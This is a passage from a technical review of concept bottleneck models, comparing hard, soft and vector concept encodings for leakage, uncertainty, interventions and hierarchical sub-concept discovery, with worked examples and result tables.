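Lockhart and colleagues write that thresholding prevents leakage completely, and Havasi and colleagues also regard hard models as safe from it. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree. Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer that soft concepts add to hard ones:

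I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

Here Ĉ stands for the soft concepts and C for the hard ones. A layer that passes on only C has no leakage by this definition.

If leakage means information beyond the concepts' true labels, hard concepts can still leak. Almudévar and colleagues call the hard layer an "ad-hoc" information bottleneck. A threshold limits each concept to one bit, but it doesn't control what information that bit carries. When every hard value is correct, the layer holds only the true labels and nothing can leak, but any errors can carry extra information.

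For example, suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail", and both are present in every image. The true concepts then allow only 50% accuracy. Now suppose the encoder wrongly outputs 0 for "tail" on a fifth of the dogs and never on a cat. A label predictor trained on these outputs can answer "dog" when "tail" is 0 and "cat" otherwise, which gives 60% accuracy. About 0.11 bits of information about the label have leaked through a strictly binary layer.

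This kind of leakage lowers concept accuracy, whereas a soft layer can leak even when every concept is correct after rounding. But even a low error rate can allow it when there are many concepts. Koh and colleagues' independent bird model got 3.4% of concepts wrong, or nearly four of the 112 in an average photograph. Independent training offers some protection, because a label predictor trained on true concepts never learns to use the errors.

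The random hard concepts show a separate problem. Their label predictors received true values, so nothing leaked in the strict sense, but a long list of meaningless binary facts still described the images well enough to predict parity correctly 78% of the time. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also count this as leakage in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*. In their model, a fixed table lists which concepts belong to each class, and a class's score is the sum of its concepts' probabilities, so concepts that two classes share cancel out when the model compares their scores.

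They tested it by removing the most important concepts, reasoning that a leaky model can make up for the loss with the remaining ones. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, a model with purely random concepts kept about 90% accuracy after losing the most important tenth of them. Sun and colleagues' model lost accuracy fastest of the models tested, but I would be cautious about that result because its concept layer is also trained on the class label.

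A concept could then become a mere sign of its class, and removing it would lower accuracy just as quickly.

Park used a more direct test in November 2026. He shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that they carried no information about the image or the answer, and retrained each model. On CIFAR-100, a hard model scored 1%, the same as chance. A "label-free" model that passes on continuous scores reached 65%, about the same as with the correct labels. This is good evidence that binary values block the graded signal, but it doesn't rule out systematic errors in concepts that the encoder can learn.

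### Keeping uncertainty

A binary value doesn't record how uncertain the encoder's prediction was. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which that uncertainty helps predict the class. Points with and without the concept overlap completely in one class, so no encoder can tell them apart, while the concept is easy to recognise in the other class. An uncertain concept prediction is therefore strong evidence for the first class, and thresholding the prediction discards that evidence.

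Their solution uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. They left it on at prediction time, ran the encoder repeatedly, thresholded each output and averaged the results. If 7 of 10 runs give a 1, the label predictor receives 0.7. They also tried averaging the probabilities without thresholding. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

| Dataset | Hard | Average of hard runs | Soft | Average of soft runs |
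|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping groups (doubt is informative) | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Separate groups (concept is uninformative) | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| Digit parity without 3s and 4s | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.3% | 64.9% |

Averaging hard runs recovers most of the useful uncertainty in the first dataset, while accuracy stays at chance in the other two. Averaging soft runs brings back the leakage because each run still reflects a point's distance from the boundary. In hard runs, a point far from the boundary gets the same value every time, however far away it is. Averaging hard runs doesn't always recover much, since it raised accuracy only from 48.6% to 59.5% on a fourth dataset, where the groups overlapped slightly.

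By the strict definition, the 95.2% is itself a result of leakage, because the true concept carries almost no information about the answer in that dataset. Lockhart and colleagues nevertheless treat it as legitimate. A user can at least interpret the signal as the encoder being unsure, but correcting the concept to its true value would remove that signal, which the label predictor depends on.

### Keeping the dependence between concepts

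Most encoders predict each concept separately, so sampling their predictions can produce impossible combinations when concepts depend on each other. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. Sampling them separately produces an animal with both in a quarter of draws and one with neither in another quarter. A label predictor that takes probabilities can learn what the pair (0.5, 0.5) means, but one that takes sampled binary values receives the impossible combinations.

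Havasi and colleagues addressed this with an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier values to predict each later one:

p(c | x) = Π_k p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1}).

If the model draws "fur", it can then give "scales" a probability near zero. Corrections to a later concept also have to affect earlier ones, so the model weights each sample by the probability it gave the corrected value in that sample. Suppose "fur" has a probability of 0.6, and "scales" has a probability of 0.02 with fur and 0.9 without it. If a user confirms scales, fur gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 and no fur gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the probability of fur falls to about 3%.

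They compared the models on CUB and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "mild hypotension". In both datasets, the concepts are sufficient for the task. Concept accuracy here means the share of cases in which the model predicts every concept correctly, which is much stricter than the usual measure.

| Model | Hospital: concepts / answer | Birds: concepts / answer |
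|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% / 45.9% | 48.1% / 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% / 48.0% | 47.9% / 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% / 47.9% | 0.1% / 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% / 46.6% | 68.0% / 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% / 48.5% | 81.4% / 81.7% |

The autoregressive model matched or nearly matched the label accuracy of the best soft models, and on the bird dataset, CUB, it predicted concepts far more accurately than they did. The CUB comparison slightly favors the hard models, which had a more flexible label predictor and trained for longer. The autoregressive model's label accuracy on CUB is almost equal to its rate of getting all 112 concepts right. Birds of the same species share a concept list in CUB, so getting every concept right is nearly the same as identifying the species.

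Havasi and colleagues found that correcting concepts improved the hard models and the independent soft model, but made the sequential and joint soft models worse. Koh and colleagues had found that corrections helped all three kinds of soft model on birds. The results may differ because Koh and colleagues entered typical logits, while Havasi and colleagues entered exact zeros and ones.

The autoregressive encoder is slower, taking 173 seconds per pass through the hospital data against 27 for the ordinary hard model. Park's model avoids the fixed order. It assigns each image probabilities of belonging to K hidden groups, each with a typical combination of concepts, and treats the concepts as independent within a group:

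p(c | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) Π_j p(c_j | group k, x).

When a user corrects a concept, the model multiplies each group's weight π_k by the probability that the group gave to the true value, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This update is exact and needs no sampling.

| Model (answer accuracy) | Birds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 67.5% | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| Hard | 67.3% | 68.8% | 38.0% |
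| Hard, with hidden groups | 72.4% | 71.5% | 40.0% |

Even the ordinary hard model came within 1.3 points of the soft model's accuracy on each dataset, so binary values need not reduce accuracy much. After five corrections on the bird dataset, the model with hidden groups reached 96.9% accuracy, against 76.8% for the ordinary hard model. The shared concept lists probably help too, since a few correct values quickly narrow down the species.

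### Choosing an encoding

Hard concepts are the best choice when people will rely on what the concepts mean or correct their values, as long as the true concepts are enough for the task. Independent training is the safest way to build such a model. If the concepts depend strongly on each other, an autoregressive encoder or hidden groups can recover much of the lost accuracy.

Probabilities make more sense when uncertain cases are common and the uncertainty matters, although averaging several runs with binary values is worth trying first. Logits give a linear label predictor the most usable information, so they suit a model whose accuracy matters more than the exact meaning of each concept. However, correcting a concept requires choosing a sensible value to replace its predicted logit.

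A builder who is unsure which to use can train a hard and a soft label predictor on the same encoder and compare them. If the soft predictor does much better, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning that the concepts are irrelevant to the task or too coarse. An expert may then be able to split a concept into finer ones that predict the label without the extra information in the soft values.

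## Representing a concept by a vector

Splitting a concept into finer ones requires new labels, which a builder may not be able to get. Another option is to keep the concept but represent it with a vector of several numbers instead of a single number. The network can then use the vector for "black wings", for example, to encode details that the label doesn't record. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known model of this kind, and later studies of concept vectors usually compare their own models with it.

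### The Concept Embedding Model

An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a list of hidden values, h. For each concept i, two small layers then turn h into two vectors of m numbers each:

cᵢ⁺ = a(Wᵢ⁺h + bᵢ⁺) and cᵢ⁻ = a(Wᵢ⁻h + bᵢ⁻).

The vector cᵢ⁺ represents the concept as present, and cᵢ⁻ represents it as absent. The function a leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero.

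Next, a scoring function uses both vectors to compute the probability that the concept is present:

pᵢ = σ(w⁺·cᵢ⁺ + w⁻·cᵢ⁻ + b).

All concepts share the weights w⁺, w⁻ and b, which keeps the model small. The model then mixes the two vectors in proportion to the probability:

ĉᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻.

Finally, the model joins the mixed vectors of all k concepts into one list of k × m numbers, from which a linear label predictor computes the answer. In the bird experiments each vector had 16 numbers, so the 112 concepts took up 1,792. The model is trained jointly, with a concept loss that compares each pᵢ with the concept's label.

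For example, suppose that m = 2 and that for one photograph the vectors for "black wings" are c⁺ = (2, 0) and c⁻ = (0, 1). Suppose also that the scoring function gives a weight of 0.9 to the first number of c⁺, −4 to the second number of c⁻, and zero to the other two. The logit is 0.9 × 2 − 4 × 1 = −2.2, so p is about 0.1. The label predictor receives

0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9).

If a birdwatcher can see that the wings are black, they set p to 1, and the vector changes to (2, 0).

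In a scalar layer, which has one number per concept, entering a 1 gives the label predictor the same value for every image. With vectors, the result still depends on the image, because the network computes both c⁺ and c⁻ from it. For another photograph of a black-winged bird, the same correction might produce c⁺ = (2, 5). Both vectors represent "black wings", but the label predictor can treat them differently.

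The concept loss does not prevent this, because it depends only on p. In the example, the second number of c⁺ has no weight in the score, so it can be 0 or 5 without changing p. Training on the task loss can therefore make that number encode anything that helps to identify the species. A real scoring function would probably give some weight to every number, but this makes little difference. With m = 16, the score is a weighted sum of 32 numbers, so the two vectors can change in 31 independent directions without affecting p.

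### Random interventions during training

Joint training alone does not prepare this model well for corrections. The mixture weights c⁺ by p and c⁻ by 1 − p, which scales their gradients from the task loss by the same factors. If p is 0.1 for an image, c⁺ gets a tenth of the gradient and c⁻ gets nine tenths, so the network learns to make c⁻ useful for images like it. When a user corrects the concept to present, the model switches to c⁺, which has had much less training on such images.

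Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues address this by making corrections during training as well, a method they call RandInt. For each concept in each training example, RandInt has a 0.25 probability of replacing p with the true label. If the true label is 1, the label predictor then receives only c⁺, so the task loss adjusts c⁺ and not c⁻. After training, the model uses its predicted p unless a user intervenes. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes RandInt as implicitly training the model to answer well after corrections.

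Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained the model with and without RandInt, and corrections helped the model trained with RandInt much more. More frequent replacement slightly lowered accuracy when nobody intervened, and the benefit levelled off at a replacement rate of about 0.25.

RandInt did not have the same effect on scalar models. It improved them slightly on a bird dataset, where the concepts are complete, and made them worse on a face dataset with incomplete concepts. When a scalar model receives a concept's true value in training, it has no vector for the task loss to adjust. If the true values are not enough to predict the answer, the label predictor may learn to depend less on each concept.

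### The 2022 results

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the model on three artificial datasets and two image datasets, using a linear label predictor throughout. The hybrid model in the table combines scalar concepts with a side channel of unlabelled units, and its concept layer contains the same number of values as the vector model's.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Binary | Probability | Hybrid | Vector |
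|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Trigonometry | 98.5% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Dot | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Birds (CUB) | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

In XOR, the input is two numbers between 0 and 1, the concepts record whether each is above 0.5, and the answer is 1 when exactly one of them is. In Trigonometry, the concepts give only the signs of two hidden numbers, and the answer is whether the sum of the numbers is positive. Probabilities do as well as vectors on this task, presumably because a probability can also reflect how large a number is. Dot uses two random arrows in a plane. The concepts record which half of the plane each arrow lies in, and the answer is whether the arrows are within 90 degrees of each other.

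The large gains on XOR and Dot are partly due to the linear label predictor. As shown earlier, a slightly more flexible predictor can solve XOR from the binary concepts alone. On Dot, a flexible predictor given the true concepts could reach at most 75%, because two arrows in the same half of the plane are within 90 degrees of each other with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75, and two arrows in opposite halves with probability 0.25. The vector model's 97.1% is well above this limit, so it must have used information that the concepts do not contain.

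The face dataset is a more realistic test of incomplete concepts. Its 256 classes are defined by eight facial attributes, and the models had labels for only six. The vector model was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the model with probabilities, and also more accurate than the ordinary network. But the hybrid model did about as well, so the extra numbers seem to matter more here than how the model attaches them to concepts. On the bird dataset, the vector model was the most accurate, although its 95% confidence interval slightly overlaps that of the model with probabilities. Concept accuracy was similar for all the concept models.

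To explain the gains, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated how much information the concept layer held during training about the input, I(X; Ĉ), and about the answer, I(Ĉ; Y). A plot of one against the other is called the information plane. In the vector and hybrid models, information about the input kept rising, while the scalar models tended to lose some of it. This fits the idea that a narrow layer has to discard useful details.

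The explanation is incomplete because the ordinary network also tended to lose information about the input but still solved XOR and Dot. The information estimates depend on how many numbers the layer has and how much noise the method adds to them, so the trends are more trustworthy than the absolute amounts.

The vector model's clearest advantage over the hybrid was in interventions. Correcting concepts greatly improved the vector model's accuracy but had little effect on the hybrid's, because the side channel stayed unchanged. On the faces, the vector model also gained far more than the scalar models. On the birds, where the true concepts are enough to identify the species, scalar models with probabilities tended to respond better to corrections, except when trained sequentially.

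The experimenters also simulated a user who enters wrong values. The scalar models quickly became less accurate, while the vector model withstood a few mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the "wrong" vector still carries useful information about the answer. This helps when a user enters a wrong value by accident, but it also means the answer depends on more than the concept values the user can see. Someone who sets "black wings" to 0 to test how much the wings matter could see a misleadingly small change.

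Vectors of 8 to 16 numbers per concept were enough on both image datasets, and longer vectors made little difference to interventions. For a single concept, such as "has white wings", the vectors of images of the same species tend to cluster together, which raises the question of what finer distinctions someone could read from them.

### Later comparisons of scalars and vectors

Three more recent studies each trained both kinds of model on the same data: *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025) and a study by Marcou and colleagues. The animal photographs come from AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. The scalar models of Marcou and colleagues pass on binary values, and the other scalar models pass on probabilities. The studies used different networks and tasks, so only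 the two figures in each row are comparable with each other.

| Study | Dataset | Scalar | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Birds | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| | Faces | 33.8% | 41.7% |
| | Animals | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Huang and colleagues (single runs) | Birds | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| | Faces | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| | Animals | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| Marcou and colleagues | Birds, 112 concepts | 69.6% | 70.5% |
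| | Birds, 22 concepts | 47.9% | 64.8% |
| | Animals, 85 concepts | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| | Animals, 9 concepts | 68.2% | 91.9% |

Vectors score higher in every row, but usually by only a few points. The larger gaps are mostly on the datasets from which Marcou and colleagues removed concepts. With only nine animal concepts, the vector model was nearly as accurate as with all 85. A linear predictor given the true values of those nine concepts reached 76.2%, so much of the vector model's accuracy must have come from information beyond them.

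These figures are for models that nobody has corrected. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) studied corrections to models that sort computer-generated pictures of robots into two types. The researchers wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, so they knew which concepts mattered. One concept list had the seven concepts in the rule. The other imitated what an annotator might write after seeing only some of the robots, and replaced the concept for pointy or flat feet with six specific foot shapes. The test robots had ten foot shapes, so every foot concept was 0 for the 40% of them that had one of the other four.

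| Concept list | Model | No corrections | All concepts corrected | Corrections by an expert who is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's concepts | Scalar | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| | Vector | 84.2% | 89.2% | 84.6% |
| Foot shapes missing | Scalar | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| | Vector | 85.8% | 87.6% | 84.5% |

An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. With the right concepts, the scalar and vector models were about equally accurate before corrections, but the scalar model gained more from corrections and clearly beat the ordinary network. With the incomplete list, the vector model was more accurate than the scalar model both before and after corrections, but it still did not beat the ordinary network. Its vectors contained information about the unfamiliar foot shapes, but a label predictor trained on the familiar shapes could not use it reliably.

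The table also shows that, on the incomplete list, a fallible expert's corrections made the vector model slightly worse than it was without them but still helped the scalar model.

Vectors can also be a disadvantage when the concepts fully determine the answer. In a second test, the models checked Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for the validity of each row, column and block. Each model could leave uncertain boards to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the rest. When the images were hard to read, the scalar model answered 58.8% of boards and the vector model only 36.4%, although the vector model's results varied a lot between runs.

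A vector is therefore most useful when the concept list has gaps that the builder can't fill. With a complete list, it adds little accuracy, and a scalar layer may respond better to an expert's corrections.

### Probabilistic embeddings

Vector representations can also include the encoder's uncertainty. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) addresses photographs in which part of the bird is out of sight. When labels are assigned to a whole species, a photograph can be labelled "buff legs" even if the legs are not visible. The paper's model, ProbCBM, represents each concept by a normal distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. The network computes the distribution's mean and variances from the image, and the variances should be larger when the concept is hard to see.

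For each concept, the model also learns two fixed vectors called anchors, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". It draws vectors z from the distribution, computes

p(present | z) = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

for each one, and averages the results. Here ‖z − z⁺‖ is the distance from z to the "present" anchor, and a is a positive number set in training. For example, if the anchors are z⁺ = (2, 0) and z⁻ = (0, 2), a vector at (1.5, 0.5) is 0.71 from the first and 2.12 from the second. With a = 1, its probability is σ(1.41), or about 0.80.

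ProbCBM differs from the Concept Embedding Model in two other ways. It is trained sequentially, so the task loss never alters the concept vectors. A correction also replaces the image's vector with an anchor that is the same for every image, so the corrected vector conveys only whether the concept is present, as a binary value would.

ProbCBM reached 71.8% accuracy on the bird dataset, compared with 70.8% for a scalar model and 75.9% for the Concept Embedding Model. In a separate comparison, a version with single vectors instead of distributions did almost as well as ProbCBM, so the main benefit of the distributions is the estimate of uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues covered the middle of each photograph, uncertainty rose for a larger share of images with ProbCBM than with the other models they tested. Correcting ProbCBM's most uncertain concepts first improved accuracy faster than correcting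 concepts in random order.

ProbCBM's uncertainty is not always reliable. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) gives examples in which a concept is visually unclear but the uncertainty is low. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that ProbCBM does not solve leakage. The digit-parity experiment showed that an encoder can pass on extra information even when it is not trained on the task loss.

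Fixed anchors make corrections easier to interpret, but they discard any useful information in the image's own vector. On the robots with missing foot shapes, ProbCBM was 86.1% accurate without corrections, 83.3% after up to three corrections, and 86.1% after all of them. Skirzyński and colleagues trace this to concepts that the encoder cannot recognise, such as whether the robot has knees. The two anchors for such a concept end up nearly identical, so a correction removes the image's information and adds almost none.

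### Reliability-enhanced embeddings

Cai and colleagues found that the Concept Embedding Model's vectors for a bird photograph often changed considerably when the same bird appeared on a different background. The vectors for one concept also differed a lot between birds that shared it. Correcting p would not undo the effect of the background, because the network computes both c⁺ and c⁻ from the altered image.

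Their Reliability-Enhanced Concept Embedding Model, or RECEM, keeps the two vectors and the mixture but adds two elements to training. The first, concept mixup, makes a concept's vectors more alike across images. When a concept is present, it blends the image's own vector with the average c̄⁺ over images that have the concept:

ċ = βc̄⁺ + (1 − β)c⁺.

An extra loss then trains the label predictor to predict the correct label from these blended vectors. If c⁺ is (2, 0), the average is (1, 1) and β is 0.5, the blend is (1.5, 0.5). At β = 1, every image with the concept would have the same blended vector, which would carry no more information than a binary 1. Concept mixup does not change the vectors of absent concepts.

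The second addition is meant to move irrelevant details, such as the background, out of the concept vectors. A separate encoder produces a vector ẑ from the hidden values h. Training penalises ẑ for containing information about the class and for being statistically dependent on the concept vectors. A decoder must also reconstruct h from ẑ and the concept vectors together, so ẑ has to contain the details that the concept vectors leave out.

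RECEM was 64.1% accurate on photographs with randomly replaced backgrounds, compared with 60.2% for the original vector model and 59.0% for a scalar model with probabilities. It also improved accuracy on the ordinary datasets, from 79.0% to 79.8% on birds and from 41.7% to 50.1% on faces. Removing either addition lowered accuracy on faces by several points.

A vector that is more reliable in this sense can still contain information unrelated to its concept. RECEM keeps class information out of ẑ, which pushes that information into the concept vectors whether or not it belongs to any of the concepts. For example, a feature that identifies a species but has no concept of its own could end up in the vector for "black wings". The remaining gap between 64.1% and 79.8% suggests that backgrounds still affect the model a great deal.

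### Beyond the labelled probability

Huang and colleagues point out that concept labels constrain a model's outputs but not the features behind them. They sorted the filters (units that respond to visual patterns) in a middle layer of each network into 16 groups, then measured what share of the filters relevant to a concept fell into that concept's main group. On the birds, the share was 41% for the scalar model and 17% for the vector model, although the vector model's concept accuracy was slightly higher. On faces, the vector model had the larger share. Because of this reversal, and because each figure comes from one training run, the results are weak evidence that vectors scatter a concept's features in general. They do show that models can predict concepts accurately using very differently organised features.

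Some builders want a concept's vector to hold more than its label. In *ConceptM3oE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply concept vectors to the diagnosis of brain tumours from microscope images, with concepts such as necrosis (dead tissue). The probability gives the pathologist a readable value, while the vector can preserve differences between cases with the same value. Because the listed concepts may cover only part of the relevant evidence, the model adds another term to each vector:

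ĉ = pc⁺ + (1 − p)c⁻ + ψ(z).

Here z stands for the network's hidden values, and ψ is a small layer that turns them into a vector of the right length. With small training sets, the model scored 66.7%, compared with 56.4% for models without concepts. But p does not affect ψ(z), so a pathologist who corrects "necrosis" changes only part of the information in that concept's vector.

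## Testing whether the layer separates fine-grained concepts

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) calls a finer distinction such as "apple" a sub-concept, and "fruit" its parent, when the training labels include only "fruit". To test whether a trained layer separates apples from pears, a builder needs to check whether the sub-concept can be read from the layer, whether it has its own component there, and whether the label predictor uses it.

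### A probe, an alignment check and an intervention

Training a probe to tell apples from pears using only the "fruit" vector tests whether the sub-concept can be read from that vector. But the probe can use any information that helps, including traces of the final answer, so it can succeed even if no part of the vector represents "apple".

An alignment check looks for a direction in the vector space that changes with the sub-concept and with little else. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) gives two conditions. The vectors for apple and pear should lie near the vector for fruit but clearly apart from each other. The step from parent to child should also be at right angles to the parent:

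(v_apple − v_fruit) · v_fruit = 0.

For example, if fruit is (3, 0, 0), apple is (3, 1, 0) and pear is (3, 0, 1), the steps from fruit to apple and pear are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and both meet the condition. If apple were (4, 0, 0) instead, the step would point along the fruit vector, and an apple would look like a very obvious piece of fruit. This is the only direction available in a layer with one number per concept.

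To test whether the label predictor uses the sub-concept, an experimenter can intervene by changing only the part of the vector that represents it and recomputing the label. If the label predictor is linear, moving the vector by d changes a label's score by w · d, where w holds the weights for that label. If w · d is the same for every label, the prediction cannot change, even if a probe can detect the sub-concept accurately.

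### Adding two digits

Hill and colleagues use MNIST-ADD, a dataset simple enough to analyse by hand. Each image shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the task is to predict their sum. The only labelled concepts are whether the first digit is above 3 and whether the second is. A label predictor given only these two concepts is most accurate when it chooses the most common sum for each combination.

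| First digit | Second digit | Possible pairs | Best guess | Pairs it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0–3 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| 0–3 | 4–6 | 12 | 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 4–6 | 0–3 | 12 | 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 4–6 | 4–6 | 9 | 10 | 3 |

If all 49 pairs are equally likely, the best possible accuracy is 13/49, or 26.5%. A scalar concept bottleneck model reached 23%. Its training loss gave extra weight to rare sums, which may explain why it fell slightly short. The Concept Embedding Model reached 92%, and an ordinary network 94%.

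The concept scores do not show this difference, because both concept models had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on the two labelled concepts. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the concept than to one without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When a concept is rare, a model that always answers "absent" has high accuracy but a ROC-AUC of only 0.5.

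The vectors must therefore hold much more information about the digits than the labels do, and the label predictor must be using it. It is less clear what the extra information is. Each vector might identify its own digit. A linear label predictor could then add the digits d₁ and d₂ by giving each candidate sum s the score s(d₁ + d₂) − s²/2, which is highest when s equals d₁ + d₂. But the network computes both vectors from the whole image, so either vector could instead hold the sum.

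### Probing for unlabelled bird concepts

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on the bird photographs with 28 of the 112 concepts, chosen at random, then fitted linear probes to predict the other 84 from the trained concept layer. The probes were 94.33% accurate on the Concept Embedding Model's vectors and 91.83% accurate on a hybrid layer of the same size, including its unlabelled units.

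These figures look less impressive next to a simple baseline. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average photograph in this dataset has about 32 of the 312 original attributes, so always answering "absent" would be right about 90% of the time on the full list. The baseline is lower for the 112 concepts, which are more common than the rest, but it is still far above 50%.

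Giving every photograph of a species the same concept labels causes a bigger problem. As Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, anyone who knows the species can look up its concepts without examining the bird. Their linear probe correctly identified the species from a Concept Embedding Model's vectors in 75% of photographs. A probe for "red belly" may therefore be detecting the bird's species rather than the colour of its belly.

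Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues interpret the clustering of vectors by species as a sign that the model has learned a hierarchy, but a probe that reads species would use the same clustering. Their own results give reason for caution. When they measured how consistently bird images with similar internal values shared a concept label, an ordinary network trained only on species scored 82%, slightly more than the scalar concept models at about 81%. The Concept Embedding Model scored 86%. They attribute the ordinary network's score to concepts that occur in only a few species.

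Information about the species probably explains much of the 94.33%, but it explains the gap between the two layers less easily. Both models identified the species about equally well (76.8% for the vectors and 77.2% for the hybrid), so the vectors seem to arrange the information so that a linear probe can read it more easily.

### Concept Splitting

A probe can find only the sub-concepts that someone has already thought of and labelled. Hill and colleagues developed a method called Concept Splitting to find others. It has four steps:

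1. Train a Concept Embedding Model on coarse concepts such as "contains vegetables". Collect the vectors for one concept, and separate the images in which the model predicts it from those in which it does not.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on each of the two sets.
3. Turn each pattern that the autoencoder finds into a new label. An image gets a 1 if the pattern is active and a 0 otherwise.
4. Train a new model on the original labels and the new ones.

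A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector e from a small number of them:

e ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ.

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features, and b is a fixed vector. One feature might be active for images with onions and another for images with carrots. A person can work out what a feature means by looking at the images that activate it most.

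The autoencoder's settings make this less certain than it sounds. Each concept vector has 16 numbers, while the autoencoder has 12,288 features and uses about 32 of them at a time. Sixteen well-chosen directions are enough to rebuild any such vector, so the autoencoder can rebuild the same vector in many ways, and its training does not favour the way that matches human concepts. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may not find meaningful concepts.

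The new model, a Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model or HiCEM, gives every sub-concept its own vector and probability. The parent's "present" vector is the sum of its sub-concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its probability. If apples have a probability of 0.9 and pears 0.2, for instance, the vector for "contains fruit" is

c⁺ = 0.9 c_apple + 0.2 c_pear.

Some sub-concepts can occur only when the parent is absent. On MNIST-ADD, "the first digit is 2" is one of these for the parent "the first digit is above 3". The parent's probability combines both kinds:

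p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻),

where p⁺ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts that require the parent, and p⁻ is the highest among those that rule it out.

A user can correct either level. Confirming a sub-concept sets its probability to 1 and its siblings' probabilities to 0, and marks the parent as present. This works for digits, because a digit can't be both 4 and 6, but less well for fruit. If a picture contains apples and pears, confirming the apples removes the pears from the vector.

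### What the discovered concepts matched

Hill and colleagues scored the discovered features against a list of likely sub-concepts, whose true labels they had kept out of training. They matched each sub-concept with the feature whose labels gave the highest ROC-AUC, as long as it was above 0.7. They dropped unmatched features, then trained the HiCEM on the rest and tested it on new images.

The table compares it with a HiCEM that has the same structure but no labels for its sub-concepts. Each kitchen image is a computer-generated scene with the ingredients for one of ten recipes.

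| Dataset | Sub-concept ROC-AUC, no new labels | Sub-concept ROC-AUC, Concept Splitting | Answer accuracy, original model | Answer accuracy, HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | 0.86 | 0.93 | 92% | 92% |
| Coloured shapes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 89% | 87% |
| Birds | 0.81 | 0.85 | 76% | 74% |
| Animals | 0.73 | 0.88 | 98% | 98% |
| Kitchens | 0.75 | 0.88 | 66% | 65% |

The new labels improved sub-concept prediction on every dataset and lowered answer accuracy by at most two points. An ordinary Concept Embedding Model trained on the same labels predicted the sub-concepts equally well, so this improvement came from the labels and not from the hierarchy. The hierarchy mattered more for interventions, since correcting sub-concepts raised accuracy more in the HiCEM than in the ordinary model on the bird and kitchen datasets, although some corrections had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

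The interventions are the best evidence that the label predictor uses the discovered sub-concepts. However, they were done on the HiCEM, which was trained with labels for those sub-concepts, so they do not show that the original model had separate components for them.

The ROC-AUC scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because 0.5 is the wrong baseline for a sub-concept. Take "the first digit is 6" on MNIST-ADD. Seven of the 49 pairs have it and 42 do not. Suppose a model knows only whether the first digit is above 3. It correctly ranks the seven pairs above the 28 whose first digit is 3 or less, and ties them with the 14 whose first digit is 4 or 5. Its ROC-AUC is

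(28 + ½ × 14) / 42 = 0.83.

A feature that merely copied the parent concept would therefore pass the 0.7 threshold.

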